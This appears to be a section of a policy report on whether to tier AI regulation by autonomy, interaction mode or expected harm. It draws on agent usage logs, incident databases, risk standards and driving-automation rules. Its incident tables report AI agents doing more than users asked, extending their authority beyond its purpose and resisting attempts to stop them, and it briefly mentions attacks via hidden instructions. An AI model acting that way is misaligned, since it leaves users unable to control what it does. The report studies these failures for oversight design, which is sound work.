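The main worked example is a lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% cause harm, for an expected loss of $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender still saves $950,000. All these inputs are assumptions, and the two versions differ only in automation, so the more automated one has to come out riskier.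 The example shows how much review could be worth, but it does not compare different kinds of system.

The second example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and infer a failure probability, p, of about 0.98. This figure is only an illustration, because a probability can't be determined from one disaster. Reducing p still comes out better in their scenarios, where stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing before launch would have cut it to $45 million.

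Srivastava and Sah also assume that the level of automation does not change the failure rate. But the rate could fall if a company tests an autonomous system more carefully, or rise if the company trusts the system and tests it less. Srivastava and Sah suspect that Knight Capital's automation discouraged testing. They add that an agent's errors can compound over several actions before anyone notices, which would raise severity as well as q. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a similar formula by counting the steps between a failure and its detection. Finally, Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure, which leaves out the harm a criminal can do with a system that works as intended.

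They have not tested the model, but they describe the data that a test would need:

- More than 500 incidents from several fields, at least 75 of them involving little automation. This would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm.
- Automation levels assigned by experts who agree closely, with a kappa above 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.
- Losses in amounts that researchers can compare, although money, injuries and lost rights have no common unit.
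- The number of deployments behind the incidents, so that researchers can calculate rates.
- Records of near misses, which would separate the failure rate from the chance that a failure takes effect.

Recent collections meet only some of these conditions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 695 incidents, but it counts public reports rather than measuring how often systems fail in use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has too few cases involving human approval for a precise comparison.

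Even if we compare rates of harm, highly automated deployments might differ from others in ways that affect harm, such as the deployer's appetite for risk. Srivastava and Sah suggest studying rules that require human review above a certain transaction value. Transactions just above and just below the cut-off should be similar in most other respects, so a difference in harm between them would probably be due to the review.

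### Tiers based on expected harm

Another option is to assign tiers by expected harm itself. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes defining tiers for advanced AI in the form "X% chance of Y harm", as the nuclear and aviation industries do. The memo is based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable.

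Such boundaries imply a view about how bad different harms are. If the same limit on expected harm applies to serious and insignificant harms, these figures mean that a serious harm counts as between 17 and 95 times as bad as an insignificant one. A scheme based on mode also involves such trade-offs, but nobody has to state them. Caputo and colleagues think the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept, because companies that set their own limits have a commercial reason to set them high.

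To place a model in a tier, assessors would trace how its abilities could lead to harm, accounting for the skills of likely attackers and the chance that safeguards fail. They would repeat the assessment from before training until after release. A safety buffer, larger where measurement is poor or the risk is high, would keep borderline models out of the lower tier. Developers would measure safeguards in the same units, so they could compare how much risk each one removes for its cost.

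Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for quantifying risk because organisations already report attacks, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. They consider loss of control over an AI system and damage to fundamental rights much harder to quantify. For risks that assessors cannot quantify, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, or tiers based on capability where scenarios also fail. Tiers based on expected harm would pass the ordering test if the estimates were right, but for many systems nobody has the data to make those estimates.

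*MIL-STD-882E*, a US military safety standard, avoids the hardest of these estimates. It requires a separate method for software because engineers cannot reliably predict from past data how often a given function will fail. They instead combine the software's control over events with the severity of the worst accident it could contribute to. The result is an index that determines how thoroughly they must check the software, with 1 the most thorough:

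| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs a person or another system to complete a command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influences decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Software that only informs a decision but could contribute to a death gets an index of 3, so it needs more checking than autonomous software whose worst accident would be negligible, which gets 4. The control categories also follow q more closely than interaction mode does. For example, a screen that only displays a warning counts as semi-autonomous if the operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident. The method uses rough values for q and s and leaves out p and N, and the standard states that the index is not an assessment of risk.

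### The case for simple tiers

Every extra factor costs expert time, and a bad estimate can make a ranking worse. Statisticians describe this with the formula

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A simple rule has more bias than a complex one because it ignores relevant information. It also has less variance because it estimates fewer values, and estimates made from little data can change greatly from one sample to the next.

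*Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), tested this on rules for how much capital banks must hold against losses. The 1988 rules, known as Basel I, treated all corporate loans alike. Later, more complex rules let banks estimate default rates for groups of borrowers. The paper simulated both approaches using bond defaults from 1920 to 2011, with estimates based on the previous five years. Losses across the whole loan portfolio never exceeded the capital that Basel I required. They exceeded the capital required by the complex rules ten times as often as the designers intended, because estimated risks fell during calm years and defaults then surged.

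Part of this success came from caution, since the simple rule required about 50% more capital. For one group of fairly risky loans, however, it was safer even though it required a third less capital. The complex approach did better for the riskiest loans.

AI regulators have far less data than banks do, and models change quickly, so the argument for simple rules may be stronger for AI. But a simple rule could use severity instead of interaction mode. Asking whether a mistake could cause someone serious injury or the loss of a job might take no longer than asking whether a system can send email. If severity varies a thousandfold between systems, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is still useful.

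People can also game both kinds of rule. Under Basel I, banks had a reason to keep the riskiest loans within each category, because these earned more for the same capital. Under the complex rules, they could look for estimates that lowered their requirements. If mode were the key, a vendor could add an approval button that users press without reading. This would move an agent to a lower tier but hardly change q. If the tier depended on twelve factors, the vendor could shade its answers on any of them.

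Another argument for tiering by mode is that a regulator may care more about worst-case harm than average harm. Expected harm depends on the error rate p, which may be unknown for a new model, but a limit on what a system can change holds at any error rate. Such a limit matters most for failures that spread faster than people can respond, as at Knight Capital.

But permissions set this limit, and systems with the same mode can have very different permissions. Suppose the invented scheduler could never do more than €20 of damage per booking. If all 10,000 bookings went wrong, the harm would be at most €200,000, a third of the advice tool's average harm. If the scheduler could also delete the appointment database, the limit would be much higher, although its mode would be the same. Read-only access also doesn't limit what people do with bad advice. A worst-case approach therefore supports tiers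 based on affordances and stakes more than tiers based on mode.

### The missing values

Theory cannot give the sizes of the four factors or show how they vary together. Usage logs can help estimate N and identify the kinds of work people give to autonomous systems. Tests can estimate p for particular tasks, although p may differ in real use. Severity is harder to estimate because rare disasters can dominate the average and may be missing from a short record.

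The case for tiering by mode depends most on the value of q for advice. If people correct 95% of bad advice, an autonomous system with a q of 0.95 is 19 times as likely as an advisory one to let a mistake take effect. If they correct only half, the autonomous system is less than twice as likely to do so, and a modest difference in stakes is enough to make the advisory system riskier. Experiments can measure how often people correct bad advice, but the rate may differ between a doctor with time to check and a customer who has no other source.

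## What usage logs and incident records show

Usage logs and incident records can supply some of the values that theory leaves open. Companies that run AI models can see what customers do with them. Several groups also collect public reports of AI failures, and some of them note how much the system was doing on its own at the time.

### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool by a model, such as opening a file or sending a message. Anthropic's own model, Claude, scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial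 harm. The score is closer to severity than to risk, because it leaves out how often the action goes wrong. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently.

Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. These are six of the ten clusters it published from the extremes of the two scales:

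| Cluster | Reads or acts | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | Acts | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | Reads | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | Acts | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | Acts | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | Acts | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine monitoring of a system's health | Reads | 1.1 | 8.0 |

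The two read-only clusters differ widely in both risk and autonomy. Retrieving patient records scores well above cryptocurrency trading for risk, although it changes nothing and the agent does it on request. Routine monitoring runs with almost no human involvement and has close to the lowest possible risk score. A scheme based on interaction mode would put both in its lowest tier. A scheme based on autonomy would do worse, because it would put monitoring at the top and leave patient records near the bottom.

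Six clusters cannot show how often such reversals happen. The post gives no correlation between risk and autonomy, and one calculated from the published examples would be misleading because Anthropic picked them for being high on one scale or the other. Selecting cases that way tends to make two qualities look opposed even if they are unrelated in general. Across all the clusters, the vast majority of actions have low risk scores, autonomy varies widely, and few clusters are high on both.

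The scarcity of clusters high in both risk and autonomy doesn't show that companies are careful not to give dangerous work to independent agents, because such clusters would be scarce anyway if dangerous work were rare. If 5% of clusters were high in risk, 20% were high in autonomy and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be high in both. The data fit the cautious deployers in Srivastava and Sah's model and deployers who pay no attention to stakes equally well.

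The scores are rough. Claude assigned them using general judgement instead of fixed criteria, so Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions, not as measurements. Claude also produced both the risk and autonomy scores from the same text, so any assumption it makes about independent agents could affect both. Anthropic could not tell whether an action was real. It believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, including the one with the highest risk score in the published list, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys (risk 6.0, autonomy 8.0). The cryptocurrency trades may also have been simulations, in which case a low score would be right only for simulated trading.

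Anthropic also cannot reconstruct how the actions of a customer's agent add up, because the sample treats each call separately. A hundred deletions that each look minor are therefore counted as minor, even if their combined effect is not. The sample also overrepresents agents that work in many small steps, since 200 edits to a file count 200 times as much as one large payment. This partly explains why software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, which may include some of the most unusual uses.

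### How closely people supervise agents

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure counts actions with any apparent human involvement, not just those a person reviewed before they took effect. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand, they found that Claude sometimes labeled an action as having human involvement when it had none, but was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having none. The true figure is therefore probably lower than 73%, at least for involvement visible through the API. Some customers may have people review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

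Irreversible actions make up only 0.8% of this sample, but that is about 8,000 calls, and a few of them could account for most of the possible harm. The measure of reversibility also covers only the action itself, so retrieving the wrong patient's record counts as reversible even if a doctor then prescribes from it.

People supervised complex work less closely. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The pattern would favour ranking systems by autonomy if complex tasks also had higher stakes, but they don't always. A one-line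 change to a hospital's dosing software is much simpler than writing a compiler as an experiment, but it could do far more harm.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own products. In Claude Code, its coding agent, users approve every action by default but can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

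Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in. Anthropic concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the product that such a rule would slow down, and its data cover what users do but not whether they catch the agent's mistakes. More interruptions could mean that users are more alert, or that they attempt harder tasks on which the agent makes more mistakes. New and experienced users are also partly different people, since those who distrust the tool may quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. Checking a contract written by an agent may take a lawyer as much expertise as writing one.

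The agent supplies some of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These pauses reduce the agent's autonomy without changing its permissions, so a form that lists permissions would not record them. Anthropic does not claim that Claude stops at the right moments.

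How long the agent works alone varies widely within this one product. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. It rose smoothly across model releases, which fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly separate from capability. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A user who approves each command and one who returns after 45 minutes are working in the same interaction mode, but they have very different chances of stopping a mistake.

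### The spread of tools that act

Anthropic's logs cover only its own models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) instead examines 177,436 publicly available tools built on MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a model to sort them into perception tools, which find and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Perception tools are close to the read-only mode and action tools to the autonomous mode, except that an agent may still need permission to use an action tool.

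Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65%. A scheme that put every use of an action tool in its top tier would therefore have had about two-thirds of all activity in that tier by the end of the period. A top tier that large saves little expert time, even if its uses are riskier on average. Counting tools instead of how much they are used would hide the change, because action tools made up only 36% of the tools that Stein collected.

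To estimate stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Action tools turned up at every level, so little can be inferred about a tool's stakes from the fact that it takes actions. Tools for testing software were low-stakes, tools for building websites were medium, and tools for trading on financial markets were high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files.

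These ratings describe jobs, though, not the consequences of a tool's mistakes. One package for grading students in bulk and uploading course materials is rated low-stakes, although the EU AI Act lists some uses in education as high-risk. The usage figures are also indirect. Stein counted downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and a download shows that somebody installed a package, not that an agent used it. The count excludes tools that run on a supplier's own servers. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and the data do not show whether anything went wrong.

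### Failures at low and high autonomy

For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Canwen Wang, Qing Xiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public databases of harmful AI incidents, which hold 3,754 records between them. They found 695 cases in which something broke down between people and a working AI agent, a term they define broadly enough to include chatbots. They rated autonomy as low if the user took part at each step, and as high if the agent led the work and the user only delegated, approved or watched. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents (65.2%) and high in 242.

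Wang and colleagues sorted the breakdowns into 12 failure modes. An incident could have more than one, and all 12 occurred at both levels:

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Share at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Authority extends beyond its original purpose | 16 | 28 | 64% |
| User cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Harm cannot be repaired | 22 | 20 | 48% |
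| User cannot pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 44% |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over fails | 25 | 17 | 40% |
| Agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 35% |
| User does not know it is an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 | 28% |
| Error goes unnoticed | 114 | 38 | 25% |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 | 23% |
| Source of information is unclear | 184 | 40 | 18% |
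| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the size of the counts, because the databases contain only failures that became public, not a representative sample of all failures. We therefore can't conclude from the totals that low autonomy is more dangerous. Severe harms, consumer products and stories in the English-language press are probably overrepresented, and companies rarely publicise mistakes they caught in time. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and those at high autonomy are mostly from the later years, so some of the difference between the columns may be due to differences between older and newer products.

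The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search would have missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the true total. All 23 fit the existing failure modes, so the list of modes looks more complete than the counts.

The pattern within the table is more informative than the totals because it is harder to explain by publicity alone. Most dependency incidents occurred at low autonomy (49 of 54), while most incidents that left no time to intervene occurred at high autonomy (54 of 60). This is plausible because a person can become attached to a chatbot through conversation alone, while an agent that completes a long series of actions may finish before anyone looks. The second result also follows partly from the definitions, since high autonomy means the user is absent from many of the steps.

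The table suggests that the systems need different controls. A tested off switch does little for someone who depends on a companion chatbot, because that person does not want to switch it off. An agent with access to a live database needs a working off switch and a way to restore deleted data, but a notice that it is an AI adds little. Many tier schemes, however, assume that a higher tier needs all the controls of the lower tiers plus others. In Stanford's, for example, each level adds controls to the one below. If a scheme puts controls for dependency only in its upper tiers, or leaves them out, a conversational system in a low tier lacks protection that its record shows is needed.

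All 12 failure modes occur at both levels, so low autonomy does not rule any of them out. The low-autonomy incidents include deaths, so the harm at that level is not always minor. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure "rather than whether it produces one". Their data cannot support that claim, because even if approval steps prevented nine failures out of ten, the remaining tenth could still include every mode.

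Their account of how the harm changes is more convincing because it rests on comparing the cases rather than counting them. At low autonomy, a person usually reads the faulty output and could in principle reject or correct it. At high autonomy, the agent has often already changed something, and undoing the change depends on whether a backup or a recycle bin survived. The harm also reaches people who never used the agent and cannot stop it. In the four-factor formula, autonomy raised the chance that a fault took effect and sometimes its severity, which is the mechanism supporters of mode-based tiers have in mind.

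### A gradient that nearly disappears

The figures in *The Agent Incident Registry* seem to support such tiers most directly. Divyanshu Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The records include both real damage and weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was harmed. The registry marks a record as realised harm only if a real party experienced a consequence. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

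The main comparison uses 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. Autonomy here means the most independent action the system took during the event, regardless of what its maker had advertised.

| Autonomy | Records | Realised harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% |

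The harm shares in the last column match the gradient that a scheme based on autonomy predicts, but they are shares of records, not of uses, and they depend heavily on how each event came to light. The registry distinguishes four kinds of record: attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, safety failures with no attacker, weaknesses that somebody reported to the maker, and demonstrations by researchers. The last two hardly ever involve harm, since their purpose is to find problems before they cause harm. Among the 336 records, harm occurred in 78 of the 94 attacks and safety failures, but in only 3 of the 242 reports and demonstrations.

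The mix of routes changes with autonomy. Attacks and safety failures make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 31% for semi-autonomous agents and 56% for fully autonomous ones. The share of records with realised harm follows almost the same pattern. That share is low for assistants mainly because 76 of their 83 records came from people looking for weaknesses. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, so a single source can noticeably change the result.

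Direct standardisation is a way to allow for this. It asks what share of each group's records would involve harm if every group had the same mix of routes:

standardised share = Σ (share of all records that came by a route × share with harm among the group's records from that route)

Kumar and colleagues did this for the full catalogue of 487 records, and the gradient almost vanished. The full catalogue is a different population from the 336 records in the first comparison, however. It also includes events in which the AI was the target, events in which a person acted on the AI's output, and 44 records of physical machines without generative AI, 43 of which involved harm. Comparing 54% in one population with 45% in the other would mix up two changes. The middle column below therefore applies the same formula to the published counts for the 336 records:

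| Autonomy | Unadjusted, 336 records | Standardised, 336 records | Standardised, 487 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Approval-gated | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 32% | 45% |

Most of the gradient disappears in the smaller population too, so the change of population did not cause the flattening. Fully autonomous systems remain highest in both standardised columns, 3 or 4 percentage points above the next group. That lead depends on very few records. Among the 336, it comes from one harmful case out of 20 reported weaknesses and another out of 6 demonstrations. Without those two cases of harm, their figure would be 26% and approval-gated agents would be highest.

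The approval-gated figure is even less reliable. In the smaller population, this group has one attack in the wild and one safety failure. Both caused harm, so the formula uses a harm rate of 100% for each type of event. If the attack had failed, the standardised share would have been 11% instead of 28%. Kumar and colleagues say that cells of one or two records cannot support a firm conclusion, and this applies to both flat and steep results.

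Larger cells would not settle the matter either, because standardising could remove a real effect. If fully autonomous agents do cause more accidents per use than assistants, a larger share of their records would come from accidents and a smaller share from researchers' reports. The data show that pattern, but standardising corrects for it as a distortion. The standardised figures can show whether harm was more common among accidents that became public, but not whether autonomous agents had more accidents. Kumar and colleagues accordingly describe the adjustment as a check on the make-up of the registry and do not claim to have isolated the effect of autonomy.

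Across the 336 records, 83% of attacks and safety failures involved harm. Even this share is a poor measure of how often people stop a fault from taking effect, because a mistake that somebody catches seldom becomes news. If the registry included every near miss, the share could be far lower and might differ much more between levels of autonomy.

The 336 records also leave out much of the harm that read-only systems can do. They exclude events in which a person acted on the AI's output, which is how bad advice usually causes damage. The full catalogue has 36 of these events, and 31 involved realised harm. The registry as a whole excludes biased outputs and conventional software that ranks people or decides who is eligible for something, so many of the hiring tools that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk would not appear in it. An advisory tool could look safe in this comparison because the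 records leave out the kinds of failure it typically has.

The registry also cannot yet be used to test the rival bases for tiering. All 487 records list the tools a system could reach as unknown, and the sources rarely establish how much authority the system had or whether the damage was reversible. In 390 records, it is unknown whether a safeguard worked. The registry does provide one result relevant to affordances, which is that 92 records involved no attacker and 87 of those involved harm. Meta's Rule of Two counts the conditions for an attack through hidden instructions and is not meant to catch such failures, so a tier based only on that count would miss them.

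### Uses without harms, harms without uses

The ordering test requires data on both use and harms for the same systems over the same period, and neither usage logs nor incident records contain both. Anthropic can count a million tool calls in its logs but can't tell how many people they hurt. Incident databases can list hundreds of harms, with no record of the uses that went well.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the missing half. The 695 incidents include 242 at high autonomy and 453 at low autonomy. If the public reported both kinds equally well, the relative rate of incidents per use would be

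(242 ÷ 453) ÷ (high-autonomy use ÷ low-autonomy use)

The answer changes completely with the assumed share of use:

| Share of use at high autonomy | Incident rate at high autonomy, relative to low |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 times as high |
| 10% | 4.8 times as high |
| 35% | About the same |
| 65% | 0.3 times as high |

These shares are hypothetical, and no published log gives the right one. Stein's 65% describes downloads of tools for agents and leaves out ordinary conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's sample covers one company's customers for a few months, while the incidents come from many companies over ten years. The share also depends on what is counted as a use. A request that sets off a hundred actions is one use if we count requests and a hundred if we count tool calls, and that choice could change the ranking of the two groups. Every figure in the second column would also need to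 be halved if journalists were twice as likely to cover a failure by an autonomous agent.

Better records would narrow the range. Wang and colleagues want incident databases to record the level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person's last input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether the outcome could be undone and who suffered the harm. Developers would also have to publish matching counts of use at each level of autonomy. Even Anthropic cannot yet produce these counts for most customers' agents, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session and does not see what happens after an agent's work leaves the API.

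## What driving automation levels show

Driving is one of the few cases in which researchers can count both harm and use, because US companies must report certain crashes and use can be measured in miles. It is also probably the longest-running case in which regulators have based a company's obligations on the level of automation. California passed its law on self-driving vehicles in 2012.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

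The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body once called the Society of Automotive Engineers. They run from 0, no automation, to 5, a system that can drive anywhere. The three in the middle matter most for regulation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), an order from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, uses SAE's definitions:

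| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, in some conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, in some conditions | The system | The system, without needing a driver |

A Level 2 car can stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead for long stretches, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take back control on request. At Level 4, anyone in the car is a passenger as long as the car stays within its limits, such as one part of a city.

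SAE designed these levels to describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving, not to rank risk. The standard's title describes it as a taxonomy and a set of definitions. The levels don't account for the car's speed, its surroundings or how well the system drives. A Level 4 shuttle crossing a campus at 20 mph ranks above a Level 2 car on a motorway at 75 mph.

All three levels share the autonomous interaction mode because the software steers and brakes in each. They differ in who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Level 2 resembles the OECD's medium autonomy, in which a system acts unless a person stops it. The driver is not a human in the loop, because the car doesn't wait for approval before it turns the wheel, and the driver may have only a few seconds to intervene.

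### What a car's level decides

In California, the important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an autonomous vehicle as one at Levels 3 to 5. It excludes driver assistance that needs a person's constant control or active monitoring. A company can therefore sell a Level 2 system without the permits that the state requires at Level 4.

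California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what a company must do before it offers a vehicle at Level 3 or above to the public:

- It must usually test for at least 50,000 miles on public roads, under a separate testing permit. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one.
- It must describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
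- It must hand over its test mileage, collision reports and records of certain braking events and breakdowns.
- It must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company designed it.

The California DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. None of this applies to a Level 2 car, even if it makes the same left turn at the same junction. Level 2 relies on the driver's duty to watch instead of a permit, test miles and a safety case.

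A company cannot avoid these rules just by labelling its system Level 2. California's DMV considers what the vehicle can do or what its maker designed it to do. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department can draw on demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the press.

Federal crash reporting also depends on the level. Under the NHTSA order, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before it, and if the result was serious enough:

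| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an opened airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |

Companies must also report some less costly damage at Levels 3 to 5, for example when no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, attributes the stricter criteria to the higher level of automation. A car's level therefore affects how much people learn about its crashes, which matters for every comparison between levels.

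### Crash rates for automated driving

The best recent estimate of a rate for Levels 3 to 5 comes from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They divided the incidents that companies reported to NHTSA by an estimate of the miles driven:

| Year | Reported incidents | Estimated miles | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
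| 2024 | 537 | 57 million | About 9.4 |
| 2025 | 1,021 | 187 million | About 5.4 |

Incidents nearly doubled, but miles driven more than tripled, so incidents per mile fell by about 40%. Anyone looking only at the count would have concluded that the vehicles were getting more dangerous. Most incidents involved property damage rather than injury.

The mileage is the less reliable half of the calculation. An industry association publishes running totals, but the last one ran to May 2025. For the rest of that year, Mengesha and colleagues used mileage milestones announced by Waymo, the largest US operator, and assumed that the company drives about 58% of all automated miles. That figure is the average of Waymo's 49% share of the miles in the association's total and its 68% share of crash reports. The rate for 2025 would be about 4.4 per million miles if Waymo's true share of miles was 49%, and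 about 7.5 if it was 68%. Both rates are below the estimate for 2024.

Changes in the reporting rules may explain part of the fall. From 16 June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor property damage at Levels 3 to 5. It also stopped requiring every company involved in a crash to report it separately. Both changes would lower the count for the second half of 2025 even if the cars drove as before. The data may still contain duplicates.

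Neither rate shows whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. Companies must report a scraped bumper that costs more than $1,000 to repair, but many human drivers would not report it to the police. A fair comparison has to match crashes by severity and location. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo attempted this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

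Waymo's employees did the analysis, and the company has an interest in the result, but the analysis relies largely on crashes that Waymo must report by law. It also covers only one operator. A rival with worse software would have the same SAE level but could have a very different crash rate.

Without mandatory reports, we would know much less about autonomous vehicle collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared California's collision reports with a database of AI incidents compiled from the press. The database never had more than 4 autonomous vehicle incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). Judgements based on each series about whether the problem was growing or under control agreed little more often than they would by chance.

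Abraham and colleagues also excluded Tesla incidents from one part of their analysis, because a person was supervising in all of them and the cars were "thus not 'autonomous'". This follows from the definition, but it means a Level 2 crash can be left out of the record of automated driving because a driver was supposed to prevent it.

Official data can be a poor measure of safety. California used to require companies to report disengagements, which occur each time a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode. The count included routine and precautionary interventions, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. The state dropped the requirement because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and it now asks companies to report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. Doctors' override rates for AI diagnoses have the same weakness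 as disengagement counts.

### A fatal trip at Level 2

On 7 May 2016, a man was driving a Tesla Model S through northern Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver assistance features. Autopilot was a Level 2 system because it both controlled the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead and steered the car within its lane. Near Williston, a truck turned left across the highway in front of him. The Tesla went under the trailer at 74 mph, which tore off the roof and killed him.

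The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's records. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During those 37 minutes, the system detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. The longest stretch between warnings with no hands detected was nearly six minutes.

The car was designed to keep him involved. If it sensed no force on the wheel, it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and would finally have slowed to a stop. It showed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never reached the second chime. Touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. Above 45 mph, the software allowed one to five minutes of hands-free driving before the first message. A United Nations rule adopted around that time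 required a warning after 15 seconds and required the system to switch off after a minute.

The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, nearly two minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had about ten seconds to see the truck and respond, but he neither braked nor steered. Autopilot did not react either, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise traffic crossing its path.

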